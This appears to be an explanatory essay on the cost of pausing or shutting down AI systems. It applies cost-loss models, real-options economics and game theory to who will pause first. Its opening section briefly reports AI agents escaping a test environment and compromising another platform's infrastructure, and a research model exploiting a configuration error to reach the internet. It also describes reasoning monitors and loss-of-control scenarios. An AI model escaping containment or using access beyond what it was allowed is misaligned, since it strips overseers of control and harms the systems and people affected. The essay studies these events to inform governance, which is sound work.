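# The cost of using a stop capability, and who will pause AI first

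## What is a stop capability, and what does it cost to use one?

A stop capability is the technical, legal and organisational means to halt an AI system's training, release or operation. The technical part is a command that cuts a model off from its servers. Someone must also have the right to give that command, and be on duty, well informed and confident that colleagues will comply. The subject became urgent in 2026. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how in July some 1,200 AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment at the American developer OpenAI, and how 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and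 colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, start from that admission and ask who has the power to stop anything.

People can have a stop capability and not use it. Before dawn on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. As Perez tells it, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Everyone there had the right to press the button, at almost no cost to themselves. People may therefore fail to stop a machine even when the cost is low, and a high cost gives them one more reason not to.

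Stops are also rare when AI systems do harm. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently code some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. The models found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority if the harm was informational or economic, and mostly technical capacity if the system acted physically or on its own. These findings concern gaps in the stop capability itself, so they don't show how often someone with both the authority and the means to stop a system let it run because of the cost.

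The exercise cost of a stop capability is everything a party loses by using it. The build cost is what the party spends to create and maintain the capability before using it. OpenAI's new response system has both. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous, and the responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitor and the on-call staff are build costs, which OpenAI pays even in a year without alarms. Whatever it loses when a responder pauses an activity is an exercise cost.

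Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a stop authority which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and they want an independent observer at the test. A realistic test interrupts real work, so proving that a stop capability works means bearing a little of the exercise cost in advance. Written policies take less effort than a test but are weaker evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies on several criteria, including whether they commit to pausing development when safeguards fall short. No developer scored above 50 per cent on that criterion, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. In its policy, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

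### Five kinds of stop

The party with the authority to decide on a stop is the principal. Who that is depends on how far the stop reaches.

Pausing a training run has the shortest reach. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, build them in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power; the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A developer can interrupt either stage, and its own leadership is the principal. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*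 (2026).

A developer may instead finish a model and hold back its release. The leadership is again the principal, though a government can pressure it. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, under protest, at the request of the US government. Perez notes that the government was relying on voluntary agreements, so the decision was still formally OpenAI's.

Withdrawing a model already in use affects customers, who may have built products and routines around it. The developer's leadership makes this decision too, and it can reduce the disruption with a fallback, an older model or backup system that takes over. A stop can also be limited in scope. The software company Salesforce, for instance, sells a control that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

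When a developer obeys a government order to stop, the government is the principal and the developer carries out the stop. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it went well beyond the order and withdrew both models from everyone. The department used an export-control measure. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that a bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a dedicated power to order such stops, with the company still responsible for carrying them out.

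An international halt has the longest reach, and its principal is a group of governments or a body that acts for them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI capability, especially those that lead towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), while keeping current, safe applications available.

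None of these stops is sure to end the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. Other systems and people may already have acted on a model's output by the time somebody switches the model off. The principal then bears the full exercise cost but gets only part of the benefit.

### Six parts of the exercise cost

The most visible cost of a pause is the money a developer keeps spending while work is stopped. Computing accounts for the majority of AI companies' expenses, according to the title of a February 2026 Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Much of this spending is hard to stop during a pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the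 eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments years ahead. But a developer that pauses one training run can still use the chips for other work, so the pause costs the difference between what the chips would have earned and what they earn now.

Lost revenue is what customers would have paid if the model had stayed available. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later and redeployed it worldwide on 1 July, so it could sell little or no access to the model for most of its first three weeks. Some customers presumably used Anthropic's older models in the meantime, so the loss would be smaller than the missing Fable sales.

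Lost competitive position is harder to measure and takes up more of the debate. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that pauses while its rivals continue "could lose years of work and its place at the frontier" without making the world safer. They assert this without calculating it. A two-week pause can hardly set a company back years by itself, so the claim is strongest for a long pause, or for one that drives away staff and investors.

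Stopping can also create legal liability. A customer who has paid for a year of uninterrupted service may sue if the model is shut down partway through. Perez includes wrongful activation among the events for which the law has to assign responsibility, along with stops that fail and stops that come too late. A principal can therefore face a claim whether or not it stops the model.

Coordinating a stop with others also takes effort. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system. Reaching the right people there and persuading them to shut it down could take hours, days or longer. Governments coordinating a stop have to negotiate which activities to ban, send inspectors and agree on what happens after a violation.

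The last cost of a stop is the work needed to restart. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Anthropic had to train a new classifier, a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, before Fable 5 could return. A temporary stop can also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 as a warning for AI, because it was meant to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out. A principal that fears this outcome will count the risk of a permanent stop among the costs of a temporary one.

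The mix of costs depends on the kind of stop. For a short training pause, the cost is mostly direct expense and restart work. Withdrawing a popular model adds lost revenue and liability. In an international halt that every country obeys, no developer falls behind a rival, so the competitive cost nearly disappears and coordination becomes the main cost. "Stopping is too expensive" can therefore mean different things, and reducing one of these costs may do nothing to reduce the others.

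### What customers and the public pay

All six parts fall on the principal or on the company that carries out its order, but other people lose something too. A firm whose software depends on a withdrawn model has to rewrite the software or do without it, while its own customers wait. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* argues that society may come to depend so heavily on widely deployed systems that shutting them down would cause large disruptions. It proposes that regulators require providers to keep safer, weaker models ready to take over. If AI supports essential services, an abrupt stop may be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists assumptions behind the simple "just switch it off" argument, including that the interruption would not create a greater hazard.

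Estimates of the public cost are speculative. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates $16.7 trillion in damage for an extreme scenario in which even an orderly shutdown causes decades of economic disruption. It bases this figure on the fall in global output during the first three years of the Great Depression. The *Playbook* calls the estimate conservative because the scenario lasts for decades, but using the Depression as a model is itself an assumption. The scenario also involves far more dependence on AI than one in which a single model is unavailable for three weeks.

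The division between private and public cost matters because a principal does not feel every loss equally. A developer feels its customers' losses when they cancel, sue or complain, but it may ignore the rest, which makes it too willing to stop. It may also ignore most of the harm that a stop would spare the public, which makes it too reluctant. These two errors may not cancel out. An elected government feels more of both kinds of loss, though partly as blame. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* recalls that Ray Nagin, the mayor of New Orleans, resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina reached the city in 2005. More than 70,000 people could not get out, and hundreds died. An evacuation is expensive and unpopular when a mayor orders it, while the deaths it would prevent are still uncertain.

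### The Off Switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for a global stop capability. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. They use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. A "Halt" is the use of that infrastructure to impose a global moratorium, which might last decades.

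Barnett and Scher want a Halt eventually, but they concede that the political will for one does not exist, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Building the infrastructure does not commit anyone to using it. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off-switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development" (transcript on openparliament.ca). Governments that disagree about extinction can still want the infrastructure, since the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper argues for starting early because construction could take years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) adds that the world's AI chips become harder to track as time passes, so delay may also make the job harder.

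*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* allows for different levels of stop capability, with halts that vary in length and in the range of activities they ban. It also raises the possibility of a first version that works only inside the United States. An emergency response might come first, followed by a pause of months or years, and then the long moratorium.

This argument deals mainly with the build cost. Barnett and Scher discuss the exercise cost only briefly, but they acknowledge that false alarms "could be costly" and that the historical precedents are imperfect. Earlier bans often concerned technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful, both economically and militarily, well before progress would have to stop. The exercise cost would then rise just as the switch became necessary.

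OpenAI's history gives that worry some weight. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. In her talk *Building an Off Switch for AI*, the economist Gillian Hadfield relays the columnist Ezra Klein's view that the board was supposed to work as an off switch but turned out to be "a bit of a paper tiger" with billions of dollars on the other side. Klein concluded that no off switch exists. Hadfield disagrees, and proposes a national register of advanced models and a ban on buying or selling unregistered ones, so that a government could stop a model by removing it from the register.

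Building an off switch achieves nothing if the cost of using it would deter the principal in every circumstance it could foresee, and people who trust the switch may take risks they would otherwise avoid. But the cost of using it can change. Infrastructure that shows where the chips are would also let a government that halts check whether its rivals have halted, which would reduce what it stands to lose by stopping. The principal's estimate of the danger can change too, perhaps overnight after an accident. A switch that costs too much to use today could therefore be worth using next year, provided that it already exists. For an individual decision, it is possible to work out fairly exactly how likely the harm would have to look before a principal used the switch.

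## When is stopping worth its cost to a single decision maker?

Rivals aside, a principal deciding whether to stop faces much the same choice as a fruit grower on a cold night, who can pay to protect the crop or save the money and risk a frost. Weather forecasters analyse such choices with the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to a 1922 paper by the meteorologist Anders Ångström. Applied to AI, the model gives the stop threshold, the probability of harm above which stopping is worth its cost to the principal.

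### The cost-loss rule

Protecting a crop from frost costs C, and a frost that hits an unprotected crop causes a loss of L. The probability of frost is p. A grower who protects the crop pays C whether or not the frost comes. A grower who does nothing loses L if it comes and nothing otherwise, an average loss of p × L. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L.

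This ratio is often low. Richardson collects estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The same forecast can therefore justify different decisions. If bad weather has a 10 per cent chance, the raisin grower should protect the crop, but the road authority should not grit the roads. The rule is still in use. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning system for weather forecasting, applies it to estimate the value of forecasts to different users.

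Suppose an AI developer finds signs of a serious fault in its main model. Repairing the fault means stopping for eight weeks, at $50 million a week, and restarting costs another $100 million, so C is $500 million. If the fault is real and the developer carries on, the damage, L, will be $50 billion. The threshold for stopping is C divided by L, or a 1 per cent chance that the fault is real, so the developer should stop even if it is 98 per cent sure that nothing is wrong.

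That calculation assumes that the developer would pay for all the damage and that stopping would prevent all of it. In practice much of the damage would fall on other people. If the damages exceed the company's assets, the victims bear the rest. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for this by modeling an AI firm that may be less affected by harms than society is, or may keep an outsized part of the gains. Let s be the share of the loss that the principal bears.

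Stopping may also come too late or cover too little to prevent all of the loss. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating the current model from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause in training removes the second danger while it lasts, but the current model remains as dangerous as before. Let e be the fraction of the loss that stopping prevents.

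A principal that carries on expects to lose s × p × L. If it stops, it incurs C and still expects to lose the part that stopping cannot prevent. Stopping therefore reduces its expected loss by s × e × p × L, so it should stop when p exceeds C/(s × e × L). Richardson's general version of the model gives the same threshold for a partly effective precaution, since he divides the cost by the loss that the precaution can prevent.

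If the developer bears a tenth of the $50 billion, its threshold rises from 1 to 10 per cent. If stopping also prevents only half of the damage, the threshold is 20 per cent. If the developer's engineers put the probability at 15 per cent, stopping would save the world $3.75 billion on average and cost the developer $500 million. The developer's own share of that saving would be only $375 million, so it would carry on. If the interruption also cost customers $1 billion, society's threshold would rise to 6 per cent, still far below the developer's 20 per cent.

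A more expensive stop can be easier to justify if it prevents more of the harm. Suppose the developer could also withdraw an older model with the same fault, which would raise C to $800 million and the prevented fraction from a half to nine tenths. The threshold would fall to about 18 per cent. A principal that chooses the cheapest stop may therefore rarely have a reason to use it.

### Why restart costs keep things running

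A real principal can wait a week before deciding whether to stop, but the rule so far only allows for stopping now or never. The cost of restarting makes waiting attractive. Economists study the value of being able to act later under the name "real options". In *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, Brennan and Schwartz (1985) worked out when the owner of a mine should close it and when to reopen it, if both steps cost money and the price of the metal keeps changing. In 1989, Avinash Dixit used a similar approach to analyse firms entering and leaving a market.

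A mine that loses a little money each month can be worth keeping open, because an owner who closes it has to pay to reopen it if the price recovers. The owner therefore closes the mine only when the price is well below the running cost, and reopens it only when the price is well above. Between those prices, the owner leaves the mine as it is, whether open or closed. Economists call this hysteresis, and *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that this range of prices tends to widen as the unrecoverable costs grow.

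The same thing happens to the invented developer if a review due in one week will establish whether the fault is real. In this example, the firm bears a tenth of the loss, stopping prevents all of it, and a real fault has a one-in-eight chance of causing the damage during that week. If the review finds no fault, stopping now will have wasted $150 million for the week and the restart. If the fault is real, the firm has to stop for repairs anyway, so stopping now will have cost only one extra week, or $50 million. Given these costs and its share of the expected loss, the firm should stop now if the probability of a fault is above about 21 per cent. Without the restart cost, the threshold would be 8 per cent, so a firm that puts the probability at 15 per cent would keep the model running for another week only because of that cost.

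This inertia is sensible for a mine owner, who pays for the bad months. When an AI firm waits, other people carry nine tenths of the risk. If the calculation included the full $50 billion, the threshold for stopping at once would be about 2.4 per cent. A developer can therefore be rational, on its own accounts, to keep waiting long after waiting is not worth the risk for everyone else. Reviews also overrun, and a firm that waits a week for more evidence can use the same reasoning to wait again the week after.

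Once a developer has stopped, restart costs also discourage it from resuming. If it may have to stop again soon, it will hesitate to spend $100 million on restarting, so it needs more reassurance to resume than it needed to carry on. Muehlenbachs (2014), who studied idle oil wells, notes that owners also have a reason to put off paying for permanent closure, because they might restart the well later. A well can therefore remain neither producing nor properly shut down. This gives some support to the fear that a temporary AI pause will drag on, although chips and staff are easier to move to other work than an oil well is.

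### Two things that cannot be undone

Waiting a week made sense for the developer because only an eighth of the danger fell in that week. If a real fault were certain to cause the damage before the review was finished, the threshold for stopping at once would drop from 21 to about 3 per cent, because the review's findings would come too late to help.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that a developer cannot restore after building on it, so only waiting keeps both options open. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restates their result that the case for postponing irreversible development is stronger if people will learn more about its consequences. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by waiting. A principal that stops an AI system before an irreversible harm gains the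 same advantage, because it can resume the system if the news is good, but could not undo the harm if it had continued and the news was bad.

Arrow and Fisher's result depends on the information arriving whether or not anyone builds, but some evidence about an AI system comes only from running it. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, which delays the benefits, from learning by doing, which risks expanding a dangerous technology that can't be scaled back. They conclude that holding back now preserves the option to stop later. But they assume that nobody can ever scale a technology back down, which is too strict for AI products that a developer can withdraw, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The assumption fits better when a model's files are public, because the developer cannot collect the copies.

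The principal may also lose something permanently by stopping. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A developer that loses a market lead worth $1 billion may never regain it. Suppose the invented firm would lose that lead by stopping for even one week. If the damage would come before the review ended, the threshold for stopping at once would rise from 3 to about 19 per cent. Waiting would then have a value of its own, because the firm would keep its lead if the review cleared the model.

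The faster a lead disappears, the stronger the objection that pausing could cause an irreversible loss of position. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's most advanced AI stopped improving. Gan uses that estimate as the limit on how long a regulator can delay development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that a leader pausing alone has about twelve months before the follower overtakes, but a twelve-month catch-up time was a target set for its model, so the result is not independent evidence. If the estimate is roughly right, an eight-week pause uses up about a sixth of the lead. The objection is then serious for a pause of a year or more but weak for a pause of weeks, at least for a developer that starts with a lead.

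### How many stops turn out to be needless

A low threshold means many false alarms. When the probability of harm is just above 1 per cent, about 99 stops in 100 will prove unnecessary, but the policy will still be worthwhile. The table shows the three versions of the example at the break-even point. Its last two columns cover enough stops to include one real danger.

| What the developer bears and prevents | Threshold | Needless stops for each real danger | Total cost of the stops | Loss the developer avoids |
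|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the loss, all prevented | 1% | 99 | $50bn | $50bn |
| A tenth of the loss, all prevented | 10% | 9 | $5bn | $5bn |
| A tenth of the loss, half prevented | 20% | 4 | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |

These are the worst cases that the rule allows. A principal that sometimes faces probabilities well above its threshold will make fewer needless stops for each useful one. Still, even the developer that ignores nine tenths of the damage should accept up to four needless stops for each useful one. Forecasters reason in the same way. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of rain forecasts, calculates the user's average expense by including a cost C for every precaution, whether or not the rain arrives. CAWCR's guide to checking forecasts says deliberate over-warning may be justified when missing an event costs enough, as with fog at airports.

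The grower can tell in the morning whether the heating was needed, because heating an orchard doesn't change whether there was a frost. A successful AI stop prevents the harm itself, so a necessary stop and a needless one can look exactly alike afterwards. The $500 million cost appears in the firm's accounts either way, but unless an investigation reproduces the fault, nobody can show that the stop prevented a $50 billion loss.

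This makes blame lopsided. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online forum post, describes villagers who call a boy an alarmist because no wolf appears, although he had told them that a wolf was unlikely. A principal that stops at a 20 per cent probability has about an even chance that its first three stops will all be needless. One that stops at 1 per cent has about an even chance of 69 needless stops in a row, and few chief executives would keep their jobs through that many. If the invented developer's leaders count the embarrassment of a needless stop as another $500 million in costs, their threshold for stopping rises from 20 to 33 per cent, though neither the danger nor the actual cost of the pause has changed.

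False alarms can also make the next stop less effective. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and finds that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. But Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, reports that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the previous one was false. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, extend the cost-loss model by letting the share of people who comply depend on the false-alarm rate, so the best threshold for a warning is no longer simply C/L. At an AI company, engineers and managers have to comply. If they come to discount alarms and react slowly, a stop will prevent less of the harm, and the probability needed to justify it will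 rise.

A very short stop can be worth making even when the alarm is probably false. If a pause under OpenAI's 30-minute rule cost $1 million and could save the firm $2.5 billion, it would be worth making if at least one alarm in 2,500 (0.04 per cent) signalled a real danger.

### When nobody knows the numbers

If it rains on only 20 of the 100 days to which weather forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, they can correct their next forecast. Richardson's rule assumes that they have already made such corrections. Nobody has a record of forecasts and outcomes for severe AI accidents. The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan adopts, relies on judgement for its 75 per cent probability of catastrophe if AI development runs at full speed from automated programming to systems that outperform top experts at almost everything.

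In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes development. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent but loses 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not convert the risk into money, but by the cost-loss rule the trade would be worthwhile if a catastrophe destroyed more than about a fifth of the value of those services. An irreversible loss of human control would surely do that. Someone who thinks the danger was always below 1 per cent would find the trade much harder to justify. The result also depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

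The size of the loss is no easier to estimate. If L in the example rises from $50 billion to $50 trillion, and the principal bears all of it, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. If L is human extinction and has no upper limit, the threshold is zero and any probability above zero justifies stopping. The rule then cannot separate a serious warning from a far-fetched one. It would also justify continuing, because someone can always imagine a tiny chance that stopping leads to disaster, for example by leaving a more reckless developer in the lead.

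Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that delay would lose a very large number of years of life, because people now alive will die of ageing and disease if nothing changes. He compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* is more cautious, finding that risks of a few per cent are worth accepting, and adds that selfish actors should be willing to accept more risk.

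Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting only the interests of people who already exist. Including future generations would make extinction far worse and a short delay much less important. His argument is also stronger against a moratorium of decades than against a pause of weeks. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course under many of his assumptions includes a pause, in which developers move quickly to highly capable AI and then wait briefly before deploying it fully.

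Averages are a good guide for a grower who faces hundreds of cold nights, but they can also mislead a company that may not survive its first large loss. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540*, a set of course notes, warns that a small chance of catastrophe can fall below the cost-loss ratio (C/L) and still ruin the person who ignores it. To account for this, Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person deciding. Someone who especially dreads the large loss will then act at a lower probability than C/L. But a start-up that would go bankrupt during an eight-week pause may dread the pause just as much, which would raise its threshold.

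A regulator that distrusts all these numbers could limit the pace of development instead of either stopping it or leaving it unrestricted. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a cap on how far a firm may expand a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger to set the cap.

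The threshold can also be used to test a decision not to stop, since a principal usually knows C much better than p. If the invented developer bears a tenth of a loss that stopping would halve, refusing to stop makes sense only if it believes the probability of harm is below 20 per cent. Its board can ask the engineers whether they would sign a statement that it is. A regulator, counting the whole loss and the $1 billion that stopping would cost customers, would want evidence that the probability is below 6 per cent.

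## Why is it hard to be the first to pause?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed it. No major laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that many corporate leaders had privately wanted to pause but were trapped by competition.

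The cost-loss rule cannot describe that trap because it leaves out how rivals react. A first mover is a principal that stops before knowing whether others will. It has to weigh the danger and guess what its competitors will do, while they are guessing what it will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, has several simple models of this problem, and the recommended choice depends on which model fits the developers' situation.

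### Three games

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each stop or carry on. Stopping lowers a developer's payoff by 2 units. If both stop, the danger passes and each gains 10, for a net payoff of 8. If neither stops, both get 0. The games differ only in what happens when one developer stops and the other doesn't.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does. The table gives A's result, and B's is the same with the roles swapped.

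| A's result | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 8 | −2 |
| A carries on | 12 | 0 |

If B stops, A can carry on, take B's customers and finish with 12 instead of 8. If B carries on, A gets 0 by carrying on too, but −2 by stopping. So A carries on, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 8 by stopping.

Suppose carrying on alone is worth only 5, because the winner of the race may be unable to control what it has built. With that one change, the game becomes an assurance game.

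| A's result | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 8 | −2 |
| A carries on | 5 | 0 |

A now prefers to stop if B stops and to carry on if B carries on. If both stop, neither can gain by changing course alone, and the same is true if both carry on. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium. Both developers prefer the one in which they stop, but neither will stop without enough confidence that the other will too.

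In a volunteer's dilemma, one stop is enough for everybody.

| A's result | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 8 | 8 |
| A carries on | 10 | 0 |

Each developer wants somebody to stop, and would rather that the other paid for it.

Holding back a product is often a prisoner's dilemma, since customers can buy from a rival instead. Pausing training is also a prisoner's dilemma if developers believe the leader will take nearly everything. If they fear what the race will produce more than they fear losing it, pausing is an assurance game instead. The same is true of an international halt when the governments involved share that fear.

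A volunteer's dilemma can arise when several parties can end the same incident. During the July attack, OpenAI could have shut down its agents, or Hugging Face could have blocked them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. Training pauses rarely work this way, because one developer's pause doesn't interrupt another's training run.

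### How sure the first mover has to be

Suppose everyone will carry on unless somebody pauses first. Let c be the cost of pausing first and b the benefit of being followed. If the probability that the rival follows is q, pausing first yields q × b − c on average, so it is worthwhile when q exceeds c/b. If b is 10, a party must be more than 20 per cent confident that the rival will follow when pausing costs 2, and more than 80 per cent confident when it costs 8. The formula resembles the stop threshold for a single party, but here the probability is that the rival will follow.

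Under this rule, the first mover loses the same amount of ground even when the rival follows. If the rival's stop would restore all the lost ground, the first mover loses ground only when the rival doesn't follow. The confidence it needs that the rival will follow then falls to c/(b + c), which is 17 per cent for the stop that loses less ground and 44 per cent for the one that loses more. Moving first is therefore much safer if the rival follows within days than if it follows after several months.

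A developer may also hope that somebody else will go first. In the assurance game above, if A and B must choose at the same time, A should stop only if it thinks B is at least 40 per cent likely to stop too. A needs only half that confidence when it can move openly and B can respond, so a visible, early announcement has some value in itself.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a low cost of stopping is not enough to justify pausing first. Once A has stopped, B's payoff is 8 if it follows and 12 if it carries on, so it carries on. A has no chance of being followed, so stopping first is not worthwhile at any cost above zero. Even if stopping were free, B would get only 10 by following, so it would still carry on.

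The cost of stopping can also determine which game the developers are in, because followers bear it too. Suppose that stopping costs 8 instead of 2 in the assurance game. B would then get 2 by following but still get 5 by carrying on alone, so the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Even if one developer were rich enough to bear the higher cost and pause first, the other would not follow.

### When one stop would be enough

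Low costs help more directly in the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed in 1985. Suppose that n players all know about the danger, cannot consult one another, and each act with the same probability. A player who acts is certain to get the benefit b minus the cost c. A player who waits gets b if someone else acts and nothing otherwise. If one option were better, everyone would choose it, so in equilibrium both have the same expected payoff, which means the chance that none of the other n − 1 players acts is c/b.

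Each player therefore holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that all n hold back is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| Number of players | Chance that nobody acts if acting costs half the benefit | Chance that nobody acts if acting costs a tenth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 4 | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | 46% | 8% |

Inaction becomes more likely as the number of players grows, even though any one of them could solve the problem. When acting costs half the benefit, each player acts half the time in a group of two, but only about a fifth of the time in a group of four. The riders who passed the man on the escalator may each have assumed that someone else would act. Some may also not have understood what was happening, a possibility the formula doesn't account for.

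The players can easily avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand who will act. The chosen party can't expect anyone else to do it, so it acts as long as the cost is below the benefit. An incident plan that names a single responsible company would help more than further reducing the cost of pausing.

### How one missing developer stops a cascade

Most frontier developers have more than one rival, and some may join a pause only after several others have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how such behaviour spreads, using an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so the whole crowd ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion had needed two, only the first person would have rioted, although the two crowds are almost identical.

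Suppose one of five AI developers will pause alone, and the others will pause only once one, two, three and four developers have paused, respectively. All five end up pausing. But if the second developer needs two developers to have paused instead of one, only the first developer pauses, because nobody else's requirement is met. An observer might conclude that the other four were never willing to pause, even though if any one of them had paused, the rest would have followed.

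It therefore matters whose cost of pausing falls. If the most reluctant developer needed only two others to pause first, instead of four, nothing would change, because the cascade would still stop after one developer. Reducing the second developer's requirement from two to one would lead every developer to pause. A real cascade happened among aviation regulators in March 2019, when country after country grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

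A pause that spreads this way can also unravel. Suppose all five developers have paused and the first mover resumes. The developer that needs four others now has only three, so it resumes too. Then the one that needs three resumes, and so on until nobody is pausing. In Granovetter's model, each decision depends only on how many others have acted, not on which ones. This is a serious simplification for AI, because a developer may care far more about its closest rival than about the other three together.

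### What models of the AI race find

Whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how they weigh the danger against the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, makes that comparison exact. It models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk.

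Two countries are in a race that exactly one will win. Winning is worth A and coming second is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both face the same expected loss from a possible catastrophe. Accelerating while the rival stays careful therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If that gain is larger than the expected loss from catastrophe, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they face what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game.

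For example, suppose winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, and that being the only careful country lowers a country's chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent. A country that accelerates alone gains 16 on average. If both countries count a catastrophe as a loss of 10, they will race. If they count it as a loss of 30, neither has a reason to switch, whether both are being careful or both are racing.

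Countries can revise their choice, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both countries do better in the meantime by developing carefully than by racing. As AGI comes closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating, so restraint would be hardest to maintain just before AGI arrives.

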